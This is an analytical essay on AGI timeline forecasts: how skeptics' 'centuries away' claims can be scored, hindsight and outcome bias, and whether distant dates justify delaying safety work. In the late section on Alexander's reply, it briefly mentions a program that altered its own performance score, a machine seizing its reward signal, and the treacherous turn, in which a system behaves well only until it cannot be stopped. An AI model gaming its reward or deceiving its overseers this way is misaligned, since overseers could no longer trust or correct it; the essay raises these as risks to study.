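A large revision shows that events surprised the forecaster, but the new date may still be wrong. Someone who in 2018 expected AGI in 50 years, and then learned nothing unexpected, should have said about 45 years in 2023. Hinton's estimate fell from 30–50 years or longer to 5–20 years, far more than the passage of time can explain. But people can overreact to a surprise, and Hinton had already been much too optimistic about AI replacing radiologists. The earliest dates that he and Hofstadter gave in 2023 do not arrive until 2028.

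The four reversals of 2023 are not independent evidence, because all four people were reacting to the same few systems and some were listening to each other. Hofstadter, for example, told Kim he had seen an interview in which Hinton said part of him regretted his life's work. Journalists also find a famous skeptic's conversion more interesting than a small adjustment from 2080 to 2070. The AI Impacts surveys are less prone to this problem, and they show a smaller shift in the same direction. Their date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

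A skeptic who does not revise a timeline may be right, may be using a stricter definition of AGI, or may be slow to accept contrary evidence. The best way to tell is to look at what the person said in advance would count as evidence. Ng cited poor machine translation in 2015, and when translation became good he did not publicly explain what that meant for his argument. Marcus wrote down tests and bet money on them. LeCun's examples from February 2026, a useful home robot and a car that teaches itself to drive in 20 hours, are specific enough to check. If engineers build both and he still expects human-level AI to take decades, the most likely explanations will be stubbornness or a new definition.

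## Whether "far away" can be scored: definitions and hindsight

A loose definition of AGI can protect either side from being proved wrong, because skeptics can raise the standard whenever machines reach it and optimists can lower it until machines meet it. Scoring the statement "human-level AI is a century away" requires defining human-level AI and then deciding how to judge a forecast before its date comes. The scorer also knows what has happened since the forecast was made, which can distort the judgement.

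### Rival definitions

The AI Impacts surveys set the highest bar, because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation, including physical work. Just one job that machines cannot do, such as replumbing an old house, would keep either milestone from being met.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, proposed a series of levels instead of one threshold. The team, from Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. For example, they wanted people to judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it, and to count abilities that nobody has yet put to use. They did not require physical skills. A general system's level depends on how well it does most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

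- Emerging: as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better;
- Competent: at least as well as the median skilled adult;
- Expert: at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults;
- Exceptional: at least as well as the 99th percentile;
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a translation program is compared with people who know both languages. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging.

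They also placed earlier definitions on the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, which puts their threshold at Emerging. Several academic definitions fit Competent best. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a largely independent system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues place closer to Exceptional. Two people could therefore agree on what machines will be able to do over the next fifty years and still give dates for AGI decades apart.

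The scheme is less precise about breadth than about skill. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats every system as either narrow or general, and they propose five grades of generality instead. There is also no standard list of tasks from which to work out "most". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later proposal from Google, acknowledges that the field still lacks empirical grounding for such measurements and offers a list of human cognitive abilities to test.

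*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that standard. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and gave each ability 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. In mathematics, GPT-4 got 4 points out of 10 and GPT-5 got all 10, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

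Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI. A model with full marks on everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% and not qualify. But their definition excludes physical skills and economic value, so a system could score 100% without being able to clean a kitchen.

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published an argument that human-level AI had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, were two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist. The computer scientist, Mikhail Belkin, was the theorist who had told Aaronson how much the progress of neural networks surprised him. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they used:

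- basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the best language models had met the first two, and that the third requires more than most people ever achieve. They argued that people recognise general intelligence in one another by accumulating evidence of this kind, without a single decisive test, and that AGI need not be superintelligent.

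Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on benchmarks "per se does not entail general intelligence". Benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, and he thinks Chen and colleagues mistook better and better approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. The first point is sound, and top models' poor results on Epoch AI's own office work support it. The second is harder to test, because Marcus would need a way to tell a very good approximation from the real thing. Chen and colleagues had complained about "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", which always predict failure just beyond what machines can do. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage partly answers this complaint, because it names ten achievements in advance.

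### One forecast, four verdicts

Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that human-level AI would not arrive for a century. Whether that prediction has already failed as of December 2026 depends on which definition of human-level AI the scorer chooses.

| Definition | Requirement | State in December 2026 | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence comparable to a person's | Met, by their account in February | Wrong by almost 90 years |
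| "Competent AGI", from Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Close, and open to dispute | Undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% on tests of ten mental abilities | Very probably not met | Not refuted |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Not met | Not refuted |

The "Competent" row is the hardest to fill in. The best AI agent now does 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a professional. If a typical professional would match a colleague's work about half the time, 41% is close to the median for freelance work. But these projects are only a sample of the mental work people do, and "Competent" also requires a system to learn new skills.

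Weakness in lasting memory is the main reason to doubt that any current model would score 100% on the ten abilities. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that when the run ended, the model lost what it had learned while playing unfamiliar games.

The forecast has not been refuted, but it could still be wrong. If HLMI arrives in 2040, the forecast will be wrong by that definition too, and nobody can confirm it until 2115.

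*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies a similar test to the opposite claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares the claim with five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim; three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another scorer might disagree in places.

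One of the three families that did not support the claim measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The evidence on that has since changed. According to Forrester, leading models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games that people find easy, until GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about what machines can do may never settle what AGI is, because rival definitions rest on different values. That may be true, but to score a forecast we only need to know what the forecaster meant. Brooks said in 2017 that machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people were well over 100 years away, and the article in *Nature* is barely relevant to that forecast. But most skeptics never gave a definition, so their critics now supply one for them.

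### Moving the standard

Researchers have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it intelligence. Chess is the usual example. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" for this reason.

Raising a standard is sometimes justified, because a test can turn out to measure less than people thought. The case for raising it is stronger if someone objected to the test before machines passed it. Morris and colleagues rejected the Turing test partly because it shows how easy people are to fool, which had been clear since a simple chatbot fooled some of its users in the 1960s. Ernest Davis explained what was wrong with school science exams five years before Aristo did well on one. An objection is much less convincing when someone proposes a test and decides that it doesn't require intelligence only after a machine passes it.

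Some definitions of AGI set a standard that no person meets. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one under which AI must "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", which is closer to superintelligence. A skeptic who adopts this definition can truthfully say that AGI has not arrived, but that doesn't show whether human-level AI has.

Optimists have also lowered the bar for AGI. On 6 September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In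 the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

Forrester did better by using criteria it had published in August 2025. But a system at its lowest stage of AGI only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which drops most of the meaning of "general". Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate from the definition he signed in 2025 to the tougher tasks in his bet. He agreed to those tasks at the end of 2024, before anyone knew the results, so he didn't invent them to avoid losing. But he does need to say which standard he is using whenever he says AGI has not arrived.

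Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". LeCun, who expects a longer wait, also says there will be no single moment of arrival. They may well be right, but if AGI has no arrival date, neither optimists' nor skeptics' predictions can be scored as too early or too late.

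### Scoring a forecast before its date

A forecast of AGI in 300 years also implies a probability that it arrives in the next twelve, which can be compared with what happened. In the simplest model, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median wait is *M* years, the probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*M*</sup>.

Take two people who made forecasts at the end of 2014, one with a median wait of 300 years and the other with a median of 30. By the end of 2026, twelve years later:

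- the 300-year forecast implies a 2.7% chance that AGI has arrived (1 − 2<sup>−12/300</sup>);
- the 30-year forecast implies a 24% chance (1 − 2<sup>−12/30</sup>).

If AGI has arrived, the evidence favours the shorter forecast by about 9 to 1, because it gave that outcome about nine times the probability that the longer one did. If AGI has not arrived, the evidence favours the longer forecast by only about 1.3 to 1, because it gave that outcome a probability of 97.3% and the shorter one gave it 75.8%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give the shorter one about a 90% chance of being the better guide in the first case, and about 44% in the second.

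Under this model, AGI's absence would favour the longer forecast by 9 to 1 only after about 105 years. The fact that AGI has not arrived by 2026 is very weak evidence that it is centuries away. It is stronger evidence against very short timelines, favouring the 300-year forecast by 2.2 to 1 over a forecast with a 10-year median.

Evidence that favours the 30-year forecast by 9 to 1 would not persuade everyone. Suppose someone began ten times as confident in the 300-year forecast as in the 30-year one. After AGI arrived, they should still lean slightly towards the longer forecast, by 53% to 47%, as a description of how hard the problem had been, and their mistake would have been to start with so much confidence in it.

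The model's main weakness is its assumption that the chance is the same every year. Most forecasters expect it to start low and rise as technology improves, and the spread of their estimates matters as much as the median. Suppose the first forecaster was 80% sure that the wait would be 150 to 600 years, and the second was 80% sure that it would be 15 to 60. If both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the second gives AGI a 4.5% chance of arriving by 2026 and the first gives it about one in a billion. AGI's absence by that date would favour the longer forecast by only 1.05 to 1, while its arrival would favour the shorter one by tens of millions to one.

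The calculation also ignores partial progress, because it counts only whether AGI has arrived. In 2014 machines translated badly and could not pass an eighth-grade science exam, and in late 2026 they are proving famous conjectures. A scorer should ask how probable that progress was under each forecast. If it was three times as probable under the 30-year forecast, the combined evidence would favour the shorter forecast by about 2.3 to 1, despite the absence of AGI. The factor of three is only an illustration, and any real figure would be a judgement made by someone who already knows what happened.

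### Hindsight bias

Knowing how an event turned out affects people's judgement, and they rarely notice. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

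People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, people who had been told an outcome rated it as more probable than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Telling people to ignore the ending barely helped. In the second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students tried to guess other students' answers. Those who knew the ending credited the others with 8.7 points more foresight than students without that knowledge did.

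The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". People told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11. Something similar probably happens to anyone who looks back at AI in 2015. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest now looks like an obvious signal, while the failed promises of the 1960s seem less relevant than they did in 2015.

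Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists three. A 2021 study with 890 participants reproduced the second experiment, the one closest to scoring old forecasts. The other two failed, including one from 2025. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but nobody should assume they can set aside what they know just by trying.

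The bias can work against skeptics or in their favour. Critics who search old interviews for foolish remarks already know which predictions failed. If AI had stalled in 2016, the same search would have turned up Kurzweil's dates instead of Aaronson's "thousands of years". A collection of bad quotations shows that some people were wrong, but not how often skeptics were wrong or how their record compares with that of optimists.

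A skeptic's memory can be just as selective. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Someone's recollection in 2026 that they always thought AI might come soon is therefore much weaker evidence of what they believed than a written forecast from 2015.

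### Outcome bias and experts' excuses

Hindsight bias changes how predictable an event seems, while outcome bias changes how good a decision seems, even when the scorer knows the odds exactly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a man that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision 0.85 on average if he survived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven such pairs, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher on average. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

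A later experiment with 40 people showed the same pattern with gambles. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, though the odds were the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

A skeptic can therefore reason well and still get the date wrong, and an optimist can be right by luck. But Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about what the decision-maker knew when there is little other evidence. If a scientist said "centuries" and gave no reason, the early arrival of AGI would be some evidence that the scientist had no good reason. If the reasons are on record, as Allen and Greaves's are, a scorer should judge those instead.

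For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. Experts whose predictions failed often defended them by saying that the event had almost happened, that an unforeseeable shock had upset a sound forecast, or that they were wrong only about the timing.

The timing excuse can be reasonable when someone has mainly predicted *what* will happen. Simon, for example, was right that a computer would become chess champion, though it took forty years instead of ten. The excuse does not work for a forecast of *when* human-level AI will arrive. If it arrives in 2035, a skeptic who said "centuries" cannot claim to have been right about everything except the date, because the date was the whole forecast. A related problem is that Brooks's "hemming and hawing" category lets a forecaster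 accept that something looks like the predicted event without counting it.

Experts also changed their minds too little. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. He calculated how far each expert's beliefs should have moved after a surprise, given the odds the expert had stated beforehand. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs only 19%. The skeptic who preferred the 300-year forecast by ten to one should drop from 91% to 53% confidence when AGI arrives. At those rates, a typical fox would drop only to about 69% and a typical hedgehog to about 84%.

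### Rules for fair scoring

Scorers can avoid most of these errors by following four rules.

1. **Use the original wording.** A scorer should quote the whole forecast, with its date and whatever definition the speaker gave. If there was no definition, the scorer should report the verdict under both a strict and a loose one. Ng's 2015 remark was about AI that turns evil, so a machine that passes exams does not refute it.

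2. **Keep the stated confidence.** When a forecast includes a probability, a standard method is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If AGI has arrived, a forecast of 2.7% scores 0.95 and one of 24% scores 0.57. If it has not, they score 0.001 and 0.06. Nobody can calculate a score for "maybe hundreds of years, I don't know". Critics should not turn it into a firm prediction of centuries, and its defenders should not turn it into an open mind about 2030.

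3. **Judge by the evidence available at the time.** Nobody in 2015 could have cited ChatGPT, but Bostrom had already published the results of his poll with Müller, in which the most cited researchers who replied gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. A skeptic could have argued that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Saying "hundreds of years" without mentioning that many experts disagreed was a fault that people could have pointed out then, without any hindsight.

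4. **Apply the same test to optimists.** Anyone who uses the definition from *Nature* to prove a skeptic wrong must use it for Kurzweil too, which makes his date of 2029 about three years too late. Anyone who uses HLMI to defend the skeptic must accept that Kurzweil still has three years left. Neither choice rescues Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, because his own words set a higher bar than Chen and colleagues did.

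## Whether a distant date justifies waiting: the timing argument

The objection from distance assumes that work on the dangers of human-level AI can be left for later. Even if such AI is a century or more away, whether the work can wait depends on lead time, the number of years that preparation takes once people start working on it seriously. If a danger is 50 years off and takes 60 years to prepare for, work that starts now will finish 10 years too late.

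Several leading advocates of safety work argued that preparation would take a long time, and never claimed that AI was close. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014 that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to begin because they thought a good outcome would probably take "several decades of research and coordination effort". Someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 and allowed 40 years for preparation would have had about six years to spare in 2014, if the AI did not come early.

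Bostrom made a similar disclaimer in *Superintelligence*, writing that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was at hand. Russell and Dafoe quoted this against Etzioni. Other advocates did expect AI soon. Slate Star Codex quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as predicting that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. But showing that Legg's date was too early would not have answered Muehlhauser's or Bostrom's argument.

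### The chance of running out of time

What matters for the waiting premise is the chance that AGI arrives before preparations are finished. The simple model used above to score forecasts gives a rough figure. Suppose AGI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year:

1. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>.
2. At the median wait, *M*, that chance is one half, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup> = 1/2 and 1 − *p* = 2<sup>−1/*M*</sup>.
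3. If preparation takes *L* years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived when it is finished is (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup> = 2<sup>−*L*/*M*</sup>.
4. The chance that AGI arrives first is therefore 1 − 2<sup>−*L*/*M*</sup>.

| Median wait | Lead time 10 years | Lead time 30 years | Lead time 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 13% | 34% | 50% |
| 100 years | 7% | 19% | 29% |
| 300 years | 2% | 7% | 11% |
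| 1,000 years | 0.7% | 2% | 3% |

If the median arrival time for AGI is 300 years away and preparing for it takes 30 years, there is about a 1 in 15 chance that AGI arrives before the preparation is finished, even if work starts today. Starting 20 years late adds about 4 percentage points to that risk, raising it from 7% to 11%. With a median of 100 years, the same delay raises it from 19% to 29%, and with a median of 1,000 years, from 2.1% to 3.4%. These figures don't account for the possibility that half-finished preparation would still help.

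In this model, people cannot tell from the passing of time that AGI is near. If AGI has not arrived after 20 years, the median wait is still 300 years, so anyone who postponed the work because of the median has the same reason to postpone it again. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of rolls remaining is always 20, even just before the last one.

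A skeptic can reject these figures by claiming to know the date more precisely, since a narrow enough range around a distant median almost rules out early arrival. But Ng said "I don't know," which fits a wide range much better than a narrow one.

### Stakes, tractability and the alternatives

Whether a 7% chance of being unprepared justifies starting work depends on how bad being unprepared would be, how much early work would help, and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

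An example with invented figures shows how these combine. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion. If AGI arrives within 30 years, it has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and the programme cuts that chance by a hundredth, to 4.95%. If AGI takes longer, later researchers would have done the same work anyway, so the programme achieves nothing. The expected results are:

- with a median wait of 100 years, about 750,000 lives saved, at $1,300 each;
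- with 300 years, about 270,000 lives, at $3,700 each;
- with 1,000 years, about 82,000 lives, at $12,000 each.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a philosophy paper, treats malaria bed nets as roughly the most good money can do in the near future. Charity evaluators usually put the cost of saving a life with nets at several thousand dollars. The imaginary programme therefore does more good per dollar than nets if AGI is 100 years away, about the same at 300 years, and less at 1,000. But if it cut the danger by a thousandth instead of a hundredth, it would do less good than nets at all three dates. The comparison depends on both the date and the programme's tractability, for which nobody had a figure in 2015.

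The example counts only people alive now. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that the future probably holds a vast number of people and other sentient beings, and counting them would favour the programme at almost any date. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) disputes how much such reasoning can justify. In its simplest model, existential risk (the risk to humanity's survival or long-term development) is the same every century. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth only one extra century of human life, because people still face the risk in every later century. That benefit is still enormous, but not large enough to make every other consideration irrelevant.

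### The case for waiting

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worries about existential risk, made some of the best arguments for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He compared planning for distant dangers to being nearsighted. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer might then discover that AI was not the main danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she had left herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck". Ord assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, and thought that specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If human-level AI were 300 years away, the penalty for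 working early would presumably be larger.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog made the same objection with an example from computing. They suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent illegal hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box so that German spies could not read them.

Later workers also have better tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a present-day graduate student could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. He used this to argue that experts overestimate how long AI will take, but it also supports waiting. If a week's work in 2017 could replace years of work before 2012, an early start may save little time. Money invested today could also pay for twice as much labour in two or three decades at ordinary rates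 of return, as Ord pointed out.

Preparing for AGI takes people and money that present problems also need. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that the possibility of superintelligent AI did not make war, poverty, disease or climate change less pressing. He was happy to leave the singularity to a few people, "just as others should arguably spend their lives worrying about asteroid collisions".

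Aaronson's position is much better than Ng's because it allows some work to begin. Other well-known skeptics said similar things. Slate Star Codex quotes LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. In practice, the two sides therefore often disagreed about how many people should work on the problem. Aaronson said "a few" but gave no number, so it is hard to tell whether that many people were already working on it.

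Muehlhauser also admitted that waiting might help. The technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of AI research, or countries might cooperate once the danger was near, as they did under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer.

### Work that has to start early

Ord did not conclude that people should do nothing until AI was close. He thought some kinds of work were worth more the earlier people did them:

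- **Course setting.** If people are heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early wastes less effort.
- **Self-improvement.** Training or a better-run organisation pays off in every later year.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people later cannot fully make up for a late start.

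Serial depth is the most direct answer to the argument from better tools, but it was the consideration Ord was least sure of. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. If the same were true of AI safety, waiting would do little harm. He was much more confident about growth, and thought work on growth or on setting the right direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. He still wanted some technical research to start at once, partly to find out whether the danger was real and to earn the subject academic respect.

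He therefore accepted much of the skeptics' case in his advice. He treated a distant date as a reason to do less technical work for the time being, and more work that would still be useful if AI turned out differently than people expected.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do technical work early. Only people working now can help if AI arrives soon, whereas many others will have had time to prepare if it arrives late. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year is then worth a hundred times as much in a field that will receive 10 researcher-years in total as in one that will receive 1,000.

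He compared preparing for AI within 20 years with preparing for AI in 20 to 70 years, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. His first model multiplied three ratios, using the median answer for each:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come in the earlier period as in the later one.
- Present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early.
- The problem would receive 10 times as much total work if AI came late.

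The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early scenarios was about three times as valuable as extra work on later ones. His second model assumed that present work attracts future work and that the total keeps growing exponentially. It gave a ratio of 0.66, so work on later scenarios was about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the true ratio to fall between the two.

The estimates are weak evidence. Three of the four quantities in the two models came from only five answers each, all from one institute, and Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's figures could reverse the conclusion. But the structure of the argument is useful because it holds even if the timeline is very long. With a constant yearly chance and a median of 300 years, AI is 0.43 times as likely to come in the next 20 years as in the 50 after that. Cotton-Barratt's first model then favours early scenarios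 by 6.5 to 1, and the ratio hardly changes if the median is 1,000 years. A distant median makes work on both early and late scenarios less valuable compared with bed nets, but it doesn't show that people who do work on AI safety should prepare only for a distant arrival.

Cotton-Barratt also noticed a reason people might avoid such work. If the chance of early AI is 1%, then 99 times out of 100 it does not come, and in retrospect the chance will seem to have been close to zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterward. This is another case of hindsight bias, and it can discourage people from taking reasonable precautions.

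Alexander answered his readers in May 2015 in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, on Slate Star Codex. He was more than 95% confident of each of three claims: that people would eventually build human-level AI unless humanity blew itself up, that AI would then become far more capable, and that human survival would then depend on its goals. He was about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015 and that people should start it at once. His doubts were therefore about whether the work should wait, and his argument did not require human-level AI to arrive soon.

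He replied to the Turing example that some problems affect whole classes of minds, so researchers can study them without knowing what future machines will look like. One such problem is wireheading, in which a person with an electrode in the right part of the brain may press the button that stimulates it thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. A machine that learns by seeking reward could similarly take control of its reward signal instead of doing its job. He had heard of a program that did something like this by changing the score that measured its performance.

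Alexander gave three reasons for not leaving such problems to later researchers. The first was that tests on weaker systems can mislead. A machine that people can easily switch off has reason to behave well, but it may act differently once nobody can stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. If so, researchers who wait for better systems to experiment on may draw the wrong conclusions. The second was that AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days or months, leaving no time to study the first human-level machines. Neither reason depends on when human-level AI arrives.

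His third reason was that hard problems take a long time. Philosophers had spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward seems to outweigh everything else, without finding a general solution, while AI researchers expected human-level AI in about 25 years. The example partly works against him, because a problem still unsolved after 345 years may stay unsolved even with an early start. Wei Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that an early start may not be enough for some of the risks, which may need a decades-long pause in AI development. For instance, knowing how to treat AI systems well may first require understanding consciousness. If preparation takes a century, even a 300-year median leaves a 21% chance that AGI comes first.

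### Asteroids, aliens and climate change

In his reply to Ng, Russell asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He also suggested that a better Mars comparison would be planning to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat. Yudkowsky credits him with another version of the argument, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. Nobody would say that nothing could be done until the aliens were closer, at least not without first trying hard to think of something.

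These comparisons refute the claim that a danger decades away needs no attention. They are less effective against the claim that nobody yet knows what to do. Engineers know that they would need to change an asteroid's path enough for it to miss Earth. Russell's asteroid is also certain to hit on a known date, while the danger from AI has no known date and may never arrive.

An undetected asteroid is a closer match. The forum essay *Timing of existential risk mitigation* describes asteroid risk as spread roughly evenly over time, which is the same as assuming a constant yearly chance. The sensible response is to keep a small, permanent group looking for asteroids and working out how to deflect them, which is closer to Aaronson's position than to Russell's. But AI differs from asteroids because companies and governments spend heavily on making it more capable, and if they succeed, the yearly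 chance rises.

Russell and Dafoe's other comparison is with climate change, which has the opposite pattern: moderate effects in the near term and potentially much larger ones later. It shows that people do act on harms many decades away. Delaying action on climate change is especially harmful because greenhouse gases accumulate. Climate scientists can also test their models against past temperatures, while people studying advanced AI had little to measure in 2015. Muehlhauser thought the study of AI risk might be where climate research was in 1975, when a few scientists had assembled an initial case and there was no consensus, or where research on ozone-damaging chemicals was in 1980, shortly before the problem proved manageable.

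### "We will see it coming"

Someone who accepts all this can still say that work should start when AI is visibly close. Etzioni's warning signs were one version of this idea. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of them, one commenter pointed out that the plan fails if the signs appear too soon before AGI. By the calculation above, a 30-year programme needs a sign that appears 30 years before AGI. Etzioni didn't estimate how long before AGI his signs would appear, and one of them, conversation, took only about three years to appear.

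In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that there will never be an agreed sign that AGI is near. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

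Yudkowsky thought the students were less afraid of wasting time than of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that leaving is acceptable, and he expected no such signal for AGI. Whenever a machine did something impressive, people could argue that the task had been easier than it looked. As he had told Aaronson in 2008, people who do not know how to build AI mistake their ignorance for evidence that it is far away, and he expected experts to keep making this mistake until very near the end.

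Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said that a robot would not put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. A new result soon raised the best Winograd score to about 70%, but even GPT-2 fell short of 80% in early 2019. So an expert could make a correct two-year forecast when pressed. But Yudkowsky argued that people who could say so little about the next two years had no basis for confidence about the next fifty.

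Yudkowsky's prediction that disagreement would continue has held up well, as the 2026 dispute over the *Nature* article shows. But he went too far in saying that nothing short of a working AGI would make people feel free to act. ChatGPT partly had that effect, judging by the public reversals of 2023.

The essay's argument is also compatible with a more disciplined kind of waiting, in which a funder commits in advance to starting a particular project when AI passes a particular test. This does not require everyone to agree. One commenter made a similar suggestion, observing that people obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. Yudkowsky replied to such proposals that nobody had convincingly explained what the sign would be, how many years it would leave, and which projects should start only then. That was a fair challenge to skeptics who wanted to wait, and saying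 there was "plenty of time" did not answer it.

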